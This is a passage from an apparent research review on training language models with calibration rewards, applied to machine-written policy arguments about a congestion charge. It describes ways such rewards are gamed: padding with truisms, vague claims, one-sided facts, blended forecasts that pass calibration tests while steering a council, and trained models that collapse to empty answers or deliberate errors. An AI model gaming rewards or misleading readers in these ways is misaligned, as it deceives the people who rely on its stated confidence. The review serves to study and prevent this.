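| Traffic in the zone will fall | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.11 |
| Shops in the zone will gain trade | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The charge will end asthma in the city | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The zone contains roads | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Without the correctness reward, the best choice is the false claim about asthma, honestly labelled 0%. The raters liked the claim and ignored the label, and the Brier score does not penalize a 0% label on a false claim. A text full of such claims would be perfectly calibrated, but it would mislead anyone who read the sentences and skipped the numbers.

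The correctness reward puts the traffic claim first and the asthma claim last. It also raises the truism about roads to second place, only 0.06 behind the traffic claim. If the chance that traffic falls were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the traffic claim would earn 0.94 and rank below the truism.

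## Theory: which claims can be scored, and how a calibrated writer can still mislead

Anyone can check the truism about roads, but many sentences in an ordinary argument have no outcome to check, so a scoring rule can't grade them. The writer also usually decides which gradable sentences to include.

### Sorting the statements in an argument

Statements differ in when, if ever, they can be checked. Some can be checked now, and forecasts can be checked later. A causal or counterfactual statement compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and nobody observes the alternative. An evaluative statement concerns what is good or fair, or what someone should do, and observation alone can't settle it. The table sorts the statements in an invented argument for a congestion charge by these types.

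| Sentence | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Buses in the centre averaged 7 miles an hour last year. | Checkable now | The operator's records |
| With the charge, a fifth fewer cars will enter the zone within a year. | Checkable after an event | Camera counts, if the council adopts the charge |
| Traffic in the next city fell because of its charge. | Causal | Nothing directly, though a study can estimate the effect |
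| A transport economist expects shops to gain trade. | Checkable now | The economist's published remarks |
| Drivers should pay for the delay they cause. | Evaluative | Nothing |
| The council should adopt the charge. | Evaluative | Nothing |

The forecast about cars has an unstated condition, that the council adopts the charge. If the council votes it down, nobody learns what the charge would have done. Training can then use only forecasts about charges that councils adopted, and councils may adopt charges mainly where they expect them to work.

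A developer could replace the causal sentence with a forecast that can later be checked, such as "the transport ministry's evaluation will put the effect above 10%". This tests whether the writer can predict the study's result, including any errors in it.

Scoring the sentence about the economist gives the writer a loophole. The claim-extraction rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treat "X predicts Y" as a verifiable fact about what X said, even if Y is speculation. A writer can therefore state 99% confidence that the economist made the prediction and score almost perfectly, while leading the reader to believe that shops will gain trade. To close the loophole, the developer would have to require a second confidence for the prediction itself.

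Most statements in real policy arguments may be evaluative. For *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments*, Park and Cardie had annotators label 731 public comments on an American debt collection rule. Of the 4,931 units in those comments, 44% were value judgements, 17% were proposals for action, and 23% were personal testimony, which outsiders can seldom check. Only 16% were factual claims that public evidence could verify. That category excludes predictions, so a developer willing to wait for outcomes could score somewhat more of the units. The topic also matters. In *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016), 73% of the premises in arguments about prayer in schools were unverifiable.

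The mix is different in spoken politics. For *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues worked with the British charity Full Fact to sort sentences from political television into seven types. Of 4,080 sentences on which most annotators agreed, 55% were not claims at all, 10% were about quantities, 4% were predictions and 3% were about correlation or causation.

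Fact and value are also hard to separate. Park and Cardie's annotators often disagreed about sentences such as "Unfortunate, but yes they are allowed to deny due process", which reports a legal fact and deplores it. *AFaCTA* (2024) counts an opinion as a factual claim if it explicitly presents verifiable facts. The practical solution is to extract the legal claim and score only that.

### What a claim needs before anyone can score it

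A scorable claim needs a fixed meaning, a date by which it resolves and a source that settles it. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat item for less than $100 by the end of 2021. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that it was still unclear what "regularly sells" or even "restaurant" meant, and the two needed an arbiter to settle the bet.

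The psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test" catches many such problems in advance. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer. *'Operationalizable' questions* gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example that fails.

Writers can often replace a question that can't be scored with one that can. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* turns "Will Congress do a good job?" into a question about whether its approval rating will exceed 40% in the first update of a named tracker after a named day. But a legislature can do a good job and still be unpopular. Similarly, "Shops will not lose trade" could become a claim that card spending in the zone, as published by the city, will be no lower in the year after the charge starts than in the year before. But a few large stores could raise that total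 while small shops close.

Writing such questions takes work even when machines do most of it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents draft 14,073 forecasting questions from news articles and company reports. Filters for quality, ambiguity and duplication left 1,499. An expert resolved 100 of these by hand and found three with no valid answer. One relied on data that a government shutdown had stopped, and the other two required data that the permitted sources did not publish. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions would need annulling, compared with about 8% historically on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

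The expert needed 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. At that rate, an argument with twenty claims would take more than four hours to grade.

### What happens to the unscored sentences

Readers usually act on an argument's conclusion, but common extraction rules drop it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* excludes "pure conclusions" along with normative opinions. The guidelines in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) are similarly based on the assumption that a high-level conclusion usually contains no verifiable claim. These rules suit a fact-checker, who wants a list of things to look up. In training, they would let a writer follow modest, well-calibrated premises with an overconfident conclusion and not be penalized for it.

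Dropping unscorable sentences also rewards vagueness. Under the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, a claim with an honestly stated probability $p$ earns $p^2$ on average. A text with one claim at 0.9 and another at 0.5 therefore averages 0.53 per claim. If the writer makes the weaker claim too vague to resolve and the developer drops it, the average rises to 0.81.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in grading questions written by language models. It gives an unresolvable question a score of zero instead of dropping it, because models could otherwise gain by asking vague questions. For the two claims above, this rule lowers the average to 0.41, so the writer does better to keep the weaker claim precise. The rule works only if good claims earn a positive reward, because under the negative Brier score alone, zero is the best possible result and a vague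 claim would count as perfect.

Scoring every unresolvable sentence as zero would also penalise value judgements, even though the case for a congestion charge, for example, needs at least one. To avoid this, a developer would have to exempt value judgements while still penalising vague factual claims. Someone would then have to tell the two apart, and a writer could avoid the penalty by phrasing a doubtful factual claim as an opinion.

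### Padding with sure things

A writer can also improve its average score by adding claims that nobody doubts. Three claims that each have a 60% chance of being true have an expected Brier score of 0.24 each. If the writer adds seven claims that are certain, the average falls to 0.072, but the reader learns nothing more about the disputed claims.

Forecasting tournaments face the same problem. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) note in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* that forecasters who choose their own questions can lower their Brier scores by picking easy ones. Zong et al. therefore compare each forecaster with others who answered the same question, subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation.

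A developer could do something similar with a baseline probability $b$ for each claim, perhaps supplied by a second model that has not seen the argument. The reward is the improvement on that baseline:

$$R=(b-a)^2-(q-a)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the writer's confidence, so honesty is still the best report. If the claim's true probability is $p$, an honest report earns

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=(b-p)^2$$

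A truism has $b=p=1$ and scores zero. A claim with a baseline probability of 30% that the writer correctly puts at 90% scores 0.36. As with the plain Brier score, the developer would still need to reward correctness to discourage claims the writer knows are false.

This reward for surprise can also favour trivia. If the baseline gives a 50% chance that last Tuesday's council meeting ran past nine o'clock, a writer with access to the minutes earns 0.25 for a fact with no bearing on the charge. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) adds a relevance requirement to training because a model might otherwise state true but irrelevant claims.

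Dai and colleagues measure relevance by how much the answer to a smaller question changes beliefs about a larger one. Let $u$ be the probability of the larger event before the smaller question resolves, and $u'$ the probability afterwards. The value of the information is the expected drop in uncertainty:

$$\text{VOI}=H(u)-\mathbb{E}[H(u')]$$

Here $H(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ measures uncertainty in bits, with a maximum of 1 at even odds. An early traffic count might move the chance that the charge survives the next election from 50% to either 70% or 30%. The count is then worth 0.12 bits, while knowing that the zone contains roads is worth 0 bits.

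The researchers took the larger questions from 293 markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Each of eight models wrote one smaller question per market. A separate model determined whether and when each smaller question had resolved, and the researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the resolution with its average in the 24 hours after. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing, and the weaker ones were statistically indistinguishable from it, so the measure is hard to use as a reward for single claims. The measure also requires a market on the larger question, and prices move for many reasons in two days.

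### True facts from one side

Relevant, surprising and true claims can still mislead. Suppose ten cities have tried a congestion charge, and traffic stayed down in five and recovered in the other five. An advocate reports each of the five successes with 99% confidence and leaves out the failures. All five claims are true, so the mean Brier score is 0.0001.

How misleading this is depends on what readers know. A reader might start with no view about how often charges work, so that every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. If they treat the five cities as a fair sample, they will put the chance of success in the next city at 6/7, or 86%. With the results from all ten cities, they would have put it at 50%. Measuring relevance doesn't solve this problem, because each success does bear on the conclusion and earns credit for moving the reader's belief.

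The omission becomes visible if someone else chooses the questions. An opponent or an editor could ask what share of cities still had less traffic after five years, and the advocate would have to state a probability for an answer it had left out. Automated question writing like Bosse and colleagues' could make this practical, although their system draws on news and reports and doesn't look for what an argument omits. Band and colleagues also take the choice away from the writer, by asking someone who has read the text to forecast the answers to questions.

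The result then depends on who chooses the questions and when. An editor who dislikes the charge can ask only about its failures. If the writer sees the questions before writing, it can cover those points and leave out others. If the editor writes them after reading the text, they can target its gaps, but the writer may have to answer in an appendix that few people read. Only resolvable questions can be scored, so an outside editor can't get the evaluative premises scored either.

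### Honest premises and an unstated conclusion

An argument can give honest confidence for each premise and still make its conclusion look stronger than it is. Take three independent premises, each with a probability of 0.8, and an argument that fails if any one of them is false. The probability that all three hold is

$$0.8^3=0.512$$

When an argument needs three independent premises, each stated with a calibrated 80% confidence, a reader may well come away about 80% sure of the conclusion, but the argument holds only about 51% of the time. With five such premises, the figure is 33%.

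Independence is a strong assumption. If the charge reduces traffic, buses will probably speed up too, so those two premises tend to be true or false together. Three premises at 0.8 can have a joint probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on how they are related, so even an attentive reader can't work it out from the premises alone.

Confidence in the conclusion can't be scored, because "the council should adopt the charge" never resolves. The writer can instead state a confidence that all three premises are true, which resolves once the premises have. If the premises are independent, a writer who states 0.8 for this joint claim instead of 0.512 adds 0.083 to its expected Brier score. This score can't test whether the three premises, if true, would justify the charge.

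Another check doesn't require outcomes at all. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test whether probabilities for related statements fit together. One of their rules requires the probability of a chain of claims to equal the product of its links:

$$P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B)=P(A,B,C)$$

A writer who gives 0.8 for each link and 0.8 for the whole chain breaks this rule, but detecting this requires the conditional probabilities. If the writer gives only a separate probability for each of the three premises and one for the joint claim, all 0.8, the numbers are consistent, because the premises might all be true together or all false together.

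A reward that applies a proper scoring rule to the premises and the conclusion together already discourages inconsistency. Suppose a writer gives a premise 0.8 and a conclusion 0.9, although the conclusion can't be true without the premise. Setting both to 0.85 would lower the total Brier score whatever happened: from 0.05 to 0.045 if both are true, from 0.85 to 0.745 if only the premise is, and from 1.45 to 1.445 if neither is. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set scores better in every possible outcome. A separate consistency check therefore mainly helps while the outcomes are still unknown.

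Language models have trouble keeping their probabilities consistent with one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models for probabilities about next-day stock returns, one question per session, and calculated the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against each model's answers. The profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked. One of the more consistent models became less consistent when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the inconsistency tenfold. An argument also links several claims and surrounds them with other text, so its probabilities may be at least as inconsistent.

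Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. More consistent models do tend to be more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues also found. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy selected consistency rules, the forecasts did no better on other rules and were no more accurate. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but checking for consistency is a poor substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes.

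### Passing a calibration test while withholding information

A writer can be vague in its numbers as well as its words. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) models an expert who knows the true probabilities and cares what the listener does. Each period, the expert announces a probability, the listener acts, and both see what happened. The expert passes the listener's test if past events forecast at 60% happened about 60% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast. The listener then takes the new forecast at face value and chooses the best action for it. If the expert fails, it incurs a penalty for that period.

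In one of their examples, wet days follow wet days 80% of the time, and dry days follow dry days equally often, so a truthful expert always announces an 80% or 20% chance of rain. An expert who announces 100% and 0% instead fails the calibration test in the long run, but one who announces only 60% and 40% can pass. This expert announces 60% on two-thirds of the days when the true chance is 80% and on one-third of the days when it is 20%, and 40% on the rest. It then rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast.

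Jain and Perchet prove that the calibration test allows only this kind of blending. The expert may merge high and low probabilities into forecasts nearer the middle, as long as each forecast matches how often the event happens when that forecast is given, but can't make forecasts more extreme than the true probabilities. The expert's best long-run payoff equals the one in Bayesian persuasion, a standard economic model in which an expert commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. The calibration test has the same effect as that commitment.

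An invented example, whose strategy follows from the theorem, shows what the expert can gain. A consultant assesses road schemes, half of them good, with an 80% chance of success, and half bad, with a 20% chance. The council builds any scheme rated at 60% or more, and the consultant earns a fee for each one built. Truthful forecasts lead the council to build 50 schemes in every 100. If the consultant instead announces 60% for all the good schemes and half of the bad ones, the council builds 75. Of those, 40 good schemes and 5 bad ones succeed, which is 60%, so the consultant passes the test and earns 25 more fees.

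If a scheme breaks even at 60%, the council gains nothing on average by following the advice and building all 75, whereas it would have gained by building only the 50 good ones.

The theorem assumes that the process is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its long-run frequencies settle down and do not depend on where it started. It also assumes that the listener knows nothing in advance about the process or the expert's strategy. The test's tolerance must shrink to zero over time, but slowly enough that honest experts rarely fail, and the penalty for failing must be large compared with anything the expert can gain from the listener's actions. A newspaper reader who meets an argument generator only once, however, has no record to test.

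An expert without inside knowledge can also pass the calibration test. Jain and Perchet build on Foster and Vohra's 1998 proof that a forecaster can produce calibrated forecasts for any process without knowing how it works. Inside knowledge does let the expert gain more from blending. A listener who ignores the test and learns from the results of past actions may do even worse. In one constructed game, the expert uses two labels honestly for the first half of the game and then swaps them. The listener adapts slowly, and the expert's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.5.

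A proper scoring rule penalizes blending because it rewards discrimination as well as calibration. In the rain example, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 with truthful forecasts to 0.24 with blended ones. The consultant's score worsens from 0.16 to 0.22, but the consultant gains 25 extra approvals per 100 schemes. Each extra approval therefore adds 0.24 to the Brier score summed over the schemes, and a consultant who values an approval more than avoiding that penalty still gains by blending.

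## Training experiments on single answers with a stated confidence

Most experiments with scoring-rule rewards use a simpler task than writing an argument. The model gets a question, gives one answer and states one confidence. It can't choose easy claims or leave out awkward facts, and researchers can immediately check its answer against a stored correct one.

### Adding the Brier score to a correctness reward

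Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The model saw eight paragraphs with each question. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest.

For each question, the model wrote 32 responses, each with reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward was correctness minus the Brier score. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy on correctness alone and asked it for a confidence after it had answered. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether that copy's answers were right.

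| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost every answer. About 37% of its answers were wrong, which accounts for its ECE of 0.37. Its AUROC was no better than chance. Adding the Brier score to the reward cut the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

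Most of that gain came from lower confidence overall. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated 62.1% confidence for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.235. The actual score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, so only about 0.025 of the improvement came from telling right answers from wrong ones. The test may understate this ability, because every test question came with both relevant paragraphs and so varied less in difficulty than the training questions. Still, the gain was modest on what a reader of an argument mainly wants to know, which is which claims to trust.

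The unfamiliar tasks were six sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Training on correctness alone left the model worse calibrated on these tasks than no training, while the combined reward roughly halved the untrained model's calibration error, though the average gap of 21 percentage points is still large. The averages also hide differences between tasks. On the common-sense questions, every method was right about 90% of the time, so a model that always stated 85% to 100% confidence looked well calibrated by coincidence.

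The mathematics experiment used 15,000 problems with numerical answers. The combined reward reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). Here the separate predictor was equally well calibrated and better at discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The combined reward matched 0.78 only after a warm-up on 500 worked examples containing uncertainty analyses by a stronger model. On unfamiliar tasks, the warm-up also made the model often write an arbitrary number in the answer field after working out the right answer, which reduced its accuracy to 43.8%. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

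Damani and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came from the reward or from the written analysis of doubts. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long. This is encouraging for arguments, because few readers would want a paragraph of doubts after every claim.

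Another comparison, a single-threshold reward that paid half a point for admitting ignorance, left the ECE at 0.31.

### How much accuracy the combined reward costs

The theorem behind the combined reward implies that a model maximizing that reward gives its best answer with honest confidence, but training may not reach that ideal. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ran the same reward as a baseline for their own method. The table compares their runs with those of Damani and colleagues. The first figure in each pair is for correctness-only training and the second is for the combined reward.

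| Experiment | Model | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7%, 61.3% | 0.38, 0.09 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7%, 61.8% | 0.36, 0.23 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3%, 54.7% | 0.43, 0.07 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9%, 54.8% | 0.40, 0.22 |
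| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6%, 66.0% | 0.32, 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | Mathematics | 59.5%, 52.1% | 0.35, 0.29 |

Calibration improved and accuracy fell in every row. Accuracy fell by less than one point in all three of Damani and colleagues' runs, but by two points in one of Lee and Lee's runs and seven in another. The two teams used different test questions, so their absolute figures aren't comparable, but the direction of change is. The improvement in calibration also varied a good deal. After the same kind of training, Qwen3-8B still had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, while the older Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.03.

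### When the reward favours deliberate errors

Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit a badly designed reward. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, under many reward schemes and measured accuracy separately on easy, medium and hard questions. The next table gives percentage accuracy on two of their four datasets. One is HotpotQA, modified by removing two paragraphs at random, and the other is DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems.

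| Reward | HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 39.4 | 41.9 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
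| Correctness and log score at 0.19 weight | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 40.6 | 42.6 |
| Evenly averaged thresholds | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 33.1 | 22.6 | 29.2 |

Damani and colleagues' larger model also collapsed when trained with the Brier score alone, and began to write empty or trivial answers with a stated confidence of zero.

With the Brier term doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, in which giving up raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below one half. On DeepMath, however, accuracy collapsed at every level of difficulty under the same reward.

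On a third dataset, BigMath, the doubled Brier term did almost no harm. Accuracy on the hard problems was 31.9%, against 32.3% for correctness-only training, even though the model was usually wrong on them and should have gained reward by giving up. The theory identifies which rewards a model can exploit, but it doesn't predict whether a model will learn to exploit them during training, which Tan and colleagues leave to future work.

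The same uncertainty applies to the log score. When Damani and colleagues combined it with a correctness reward, their 7-billion-parameter model kept an accuracy of 59.5% on HotpotQA, and they saw no sign of deliberate errors. But the test questions all kept their relevant paragraphs, so a model that made deliberate errors only when those paragraphs were missing could have passed. They also used an artificial task in which the model had to guess the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. There, their log-score model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the version with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

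Schemes that met Tan and colleagues' conditions mostly stayed close to the accuracy of correctness-only training. The clear exception was the evenly averaged threshold score on DeepMath, which lost between 13 and 20 points of accuracy. One possible reason is that this score gives little reward for improvement on difficult questions. When the model honestly states its confidence $p$, its expected reward grows with $p$ at a rate of $-\ln(1-p)$. For a question with a 40% chance of a right answer, that rate is 0.51, compared with 0.8 for correctness and Brier combined and 1 for correctness alone, so the model has only about half the usual incentive to answer better. A developer who chose this score for its strong penalty on overstatement, as seemed sensible for persuasive text, would have to watch for this loss of accuracy.

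### Training the confidence apart from the answer

A developer can protect accuracy by using the score to train only the stated confidence. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewarding Doubt* with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trivia questions. The model first wrote an answer, which the researchers treated as fixed. In a separate step, it stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers trained only this second step, with a clipped log score as the reward.

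Before training, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. The strongest baseline that required no training, sampling several answers and using their agreement as the confidence, had an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that training substantially improved calibration and the improvement carried over to medical and common-sense questions the model had not trained on.

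Damani and colleagues tried an adapted version of this approach, with the Brier score in place of the log score. They started from the model already trained on correctness and applied the score only to the analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, almost exactly what a model would get by stating 62% for every answer, so the model seems to have learned little more than its average accuracy. This may be due more to the starting point than to the method, since Damani and colleagues suspect that a model trained on correctness is a poor base for further training.

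ConfTuner, which applies a Brier loss to the confidence token, also trains only the confidence, not the answer, but it does so without trial and error. In Rewarding Doubt, the model samples one confidence and learns from the reward for that number. ConfTuner's loss covers all 101 percentages at once, so every graded answer gives information about every possible confidence. This is possible because the confidence is a short item from a fixed list. No such list would exist for doubt expressed through the wording of a whole paragraph.

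In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) train the whole response at once, but they use correctness to train only the reasoning and answer, and calibration to train only the stated confidence. They argue that a shared reward creates a conflict. If confident responses are right more often than doubtful ones, an update that makes right answers more likely also makes confident responses more likely, but an overconfident model needs to become less confident to be better calibrated.

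Their proof holds accuracy fixed while working out how to reduce the calibration error, but the combined reward of Damani and colleagues doesn't hold accuracy fixed. When a model states 90%, its Brier penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so the Brier term also favours right answers. The penalty is smaller for wrong answers only at stated confidences below 50%. The proof is therefore a doubtful explanation of the accuracy losses in the table above, although the losses are real.

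The separation worked well. With Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems, Ma and colleagues matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and beat the combined Brier reward by 4.3%. The ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

Ma and colleagues also changed what the confidence has to match. A single answer is either right or wrong, which is a noisy signal of a 60% chance of being right. The training algorithm already samples a group of answers to each question, so they also used the share of the group that was right. The variance of this share is inversely proportional to the size of the group.

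Tan and colleagues object that the resulting reward isn't a proper score, because it uses the absolute difference between the confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. For example, if the target is the average of the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the group's share of right answers, and that share is 0.6, then the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. Stating 60% gives an average difference of 0.24, while stating 80% gives 0.20, so the model scores better by overstating its confidence.

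The group's results would also be hard to use with arguments. Ten answers to the same test question are easy to compare, but ten essays on a congestion charge will contain different claims, many of which appear in only one essay.

### Confidence in the reasoning and in rival answers

An answer can be right even though the reasoning behind it is wrong. In Lee and Lee's method, the model states a confidence $r$ in its reasoning as well as a confidence $q$ in its answer. With $a$ for the outcome, as before, the reward is

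$$R=a-(q-a)^2-\begin{cases}\lambda_1(q-r)^2 & \text{if } a=1\\ \lambda_0 r^2 & \text{if } a=0\end{cases}$$

After a right answer, the extra term penalises a gap between the two confidences. After a wrong one, it penalises confidence in the reasoning.

Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics with this reward reached 56.5% accuracy, recovering most of what the combined Brier reward had lost. On unfamiliar tasks, the model became less overconfident (ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.16) but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC stayed at 0.54).

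The reward itself pushes confidence down. If both weights equal $\lambda$ and the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, a short calculation gives the best reports as

$$q^*=\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)},\qquad r^*=p\,q^*$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, a model that is 60% sure of its answer does best to state 54% for the answer and 32% for the reasoning. Honest reporting is no longer optimal, though lowering the stated confidence can still improve the calibration of a model that would otherwise overstate it.

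Lee and Lee also tested the two penalties separately. The penalty after wrong answers produced better calibration, with an ECE of 0.15 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.21 for the penalty after right answers. In theory, a model could avoid the penalty after wrong answers by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning and leaving its answer confidence unchanged, but the two confidence values probably moved together during training.

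An argument generator would need something like this, because readers care about the steps as well as the conclusion. But Lee and Lee score the confidence in the steps using only the final answer, without checking the steps themselves. They had another language model grade the reasoning afterwards, and they acknowledge that this grader makes mistakes.

A model can also give inconsistent confidences to rival answers, such as 80% for each of two answers that can't both be right. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the confidences of the distinct ones. On HotpotQA, the sums were close to 100% after training with the combined reward. On unfamiliar tasks, they often exceeded 100%, though less so than after correctness-only training.

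Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list three different answers in one response and give a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score. In one of their medical examples, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

On a dataset of medical diagnoses, where several answers can be right, the model's first answer had an ECE of 0.01, about as good as the 0.02 from single-answer training. The lists contained more right diagnoses, but the first answer was right only 43% of the time, against 55% with single-answer training. On programming tasks, the first answer's ECE was 0.37, which was poor but better than the 0.53 from single-answer training.

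The approach did worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, where the ECE of the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer training. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, which left no probability that all three answers were wrong, even though the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. A model writing about three possible explanations for a fall in traffic could make the same mistake, and readers would have little reason to suspect a fourth.

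### From test questions to arguments

All these experiments rely on an answer key. For their HotpotQA training, Damani and colleagues used a program to grade 640,000 responses by comparing short strings of text. Claims in arguments rarely come with an answer key. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes per question, and at that rate checking 640,000 claims would take about 139,000 hours. Developers would have to rely on automated fact-checking, train on far fewer claims, or both.

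The answers were also short, and the confidence was usually a number in a separate field, so the experiments don't cover essays whose wording sounds more confident than the stated number.

The rewards in these experiments also included no quality rating and nothing for changing a reader's mind. The experiments therefore can't show whether the Brier score would keep stated confidence down if raters preferred assertive answers.

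It is also uncertain whether the results hold for the most capable models. The reinforcement learning experiments described here come from universities and public research institutes and use models with at most about 8 billion parameters. None of the papers reports on a model in public use. In 2025 Damani and colleagues wrote that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning rewarded only correctness. But commercial laboratories publish only part of their training methods, so some may already use a calibration reward.

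## Training experiments on long texts with many claims

Researchers have scored texts with many claims in two ways. Some score the forecasts a reader makes after reading the text, and others score each sentence or claim directly.

### Scoring what the reader believes

Band and colleagues developed the reader-based approach. In their setup, someone reads a model's text and later faces a related question, such as a doctor who reads a machine-written case note and then has to make a diagnosis. The reader assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the model counts as calibrated if these probabilities are calibrated. The definition is relative to a particular reader because people interpret phrases like "fairly sure" differently.

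Calibrated forecasts help the reader decide what to do. Suppose a doctor assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong treatment and 0.3 to ordering more tests. The doctor should treat the most likely illness if its probability is above 70%, and order tests otherwise. Band and colleagues apply an earlier theorem to show that no other cut-off gives a lower average loss if the top probabilities are calibrated. The doctor can also calculate that average loss in advance.

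The reward is the log score of the reader's forecast. If $f_y$ is the probability that the reader gives to the true answer $y$, then

$$R=\log f_y$$

Suppose a model writes about London's congestion charge, and a reader of the text is asked when the charge began, which was in 2003. If the model writes that 2003 is almost certain, and the reader then gives that year a probability of 0.9, the text scores $\ln 0.9=-0.11$. If the model writes that 2005 is more likely, and the reader gives 2003 a probability of 0.2, the text scores $\ln 0.2=-1.61$.

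If the information available to the model when it writes gives a 60% chance that the answer is 2003 and a 40% chance that it is 2005, a text that leads the reader to assign 2003 a probability of 0.9 scores −0.98 on average. A text that leads the reader to assign it 0.2 scores −1.05, and one that leads the reader to assign it 0.6 scores −0.67, the best possible average.

The log score can reward deliberate errors when it is applied to an answer the model chose. Here someone else sets the question, and the reward depends on the probability of the true answer. If the model writes a paragraph of nonsense and labels it as nonsense, that probability stays near zero, and the model gets one of the lowest rewards available.

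A reader-based reward also depends on wording. If a text states 70% confidence but sounds so certain that the reader ends up 95% confident, the reward is based on the 95%.

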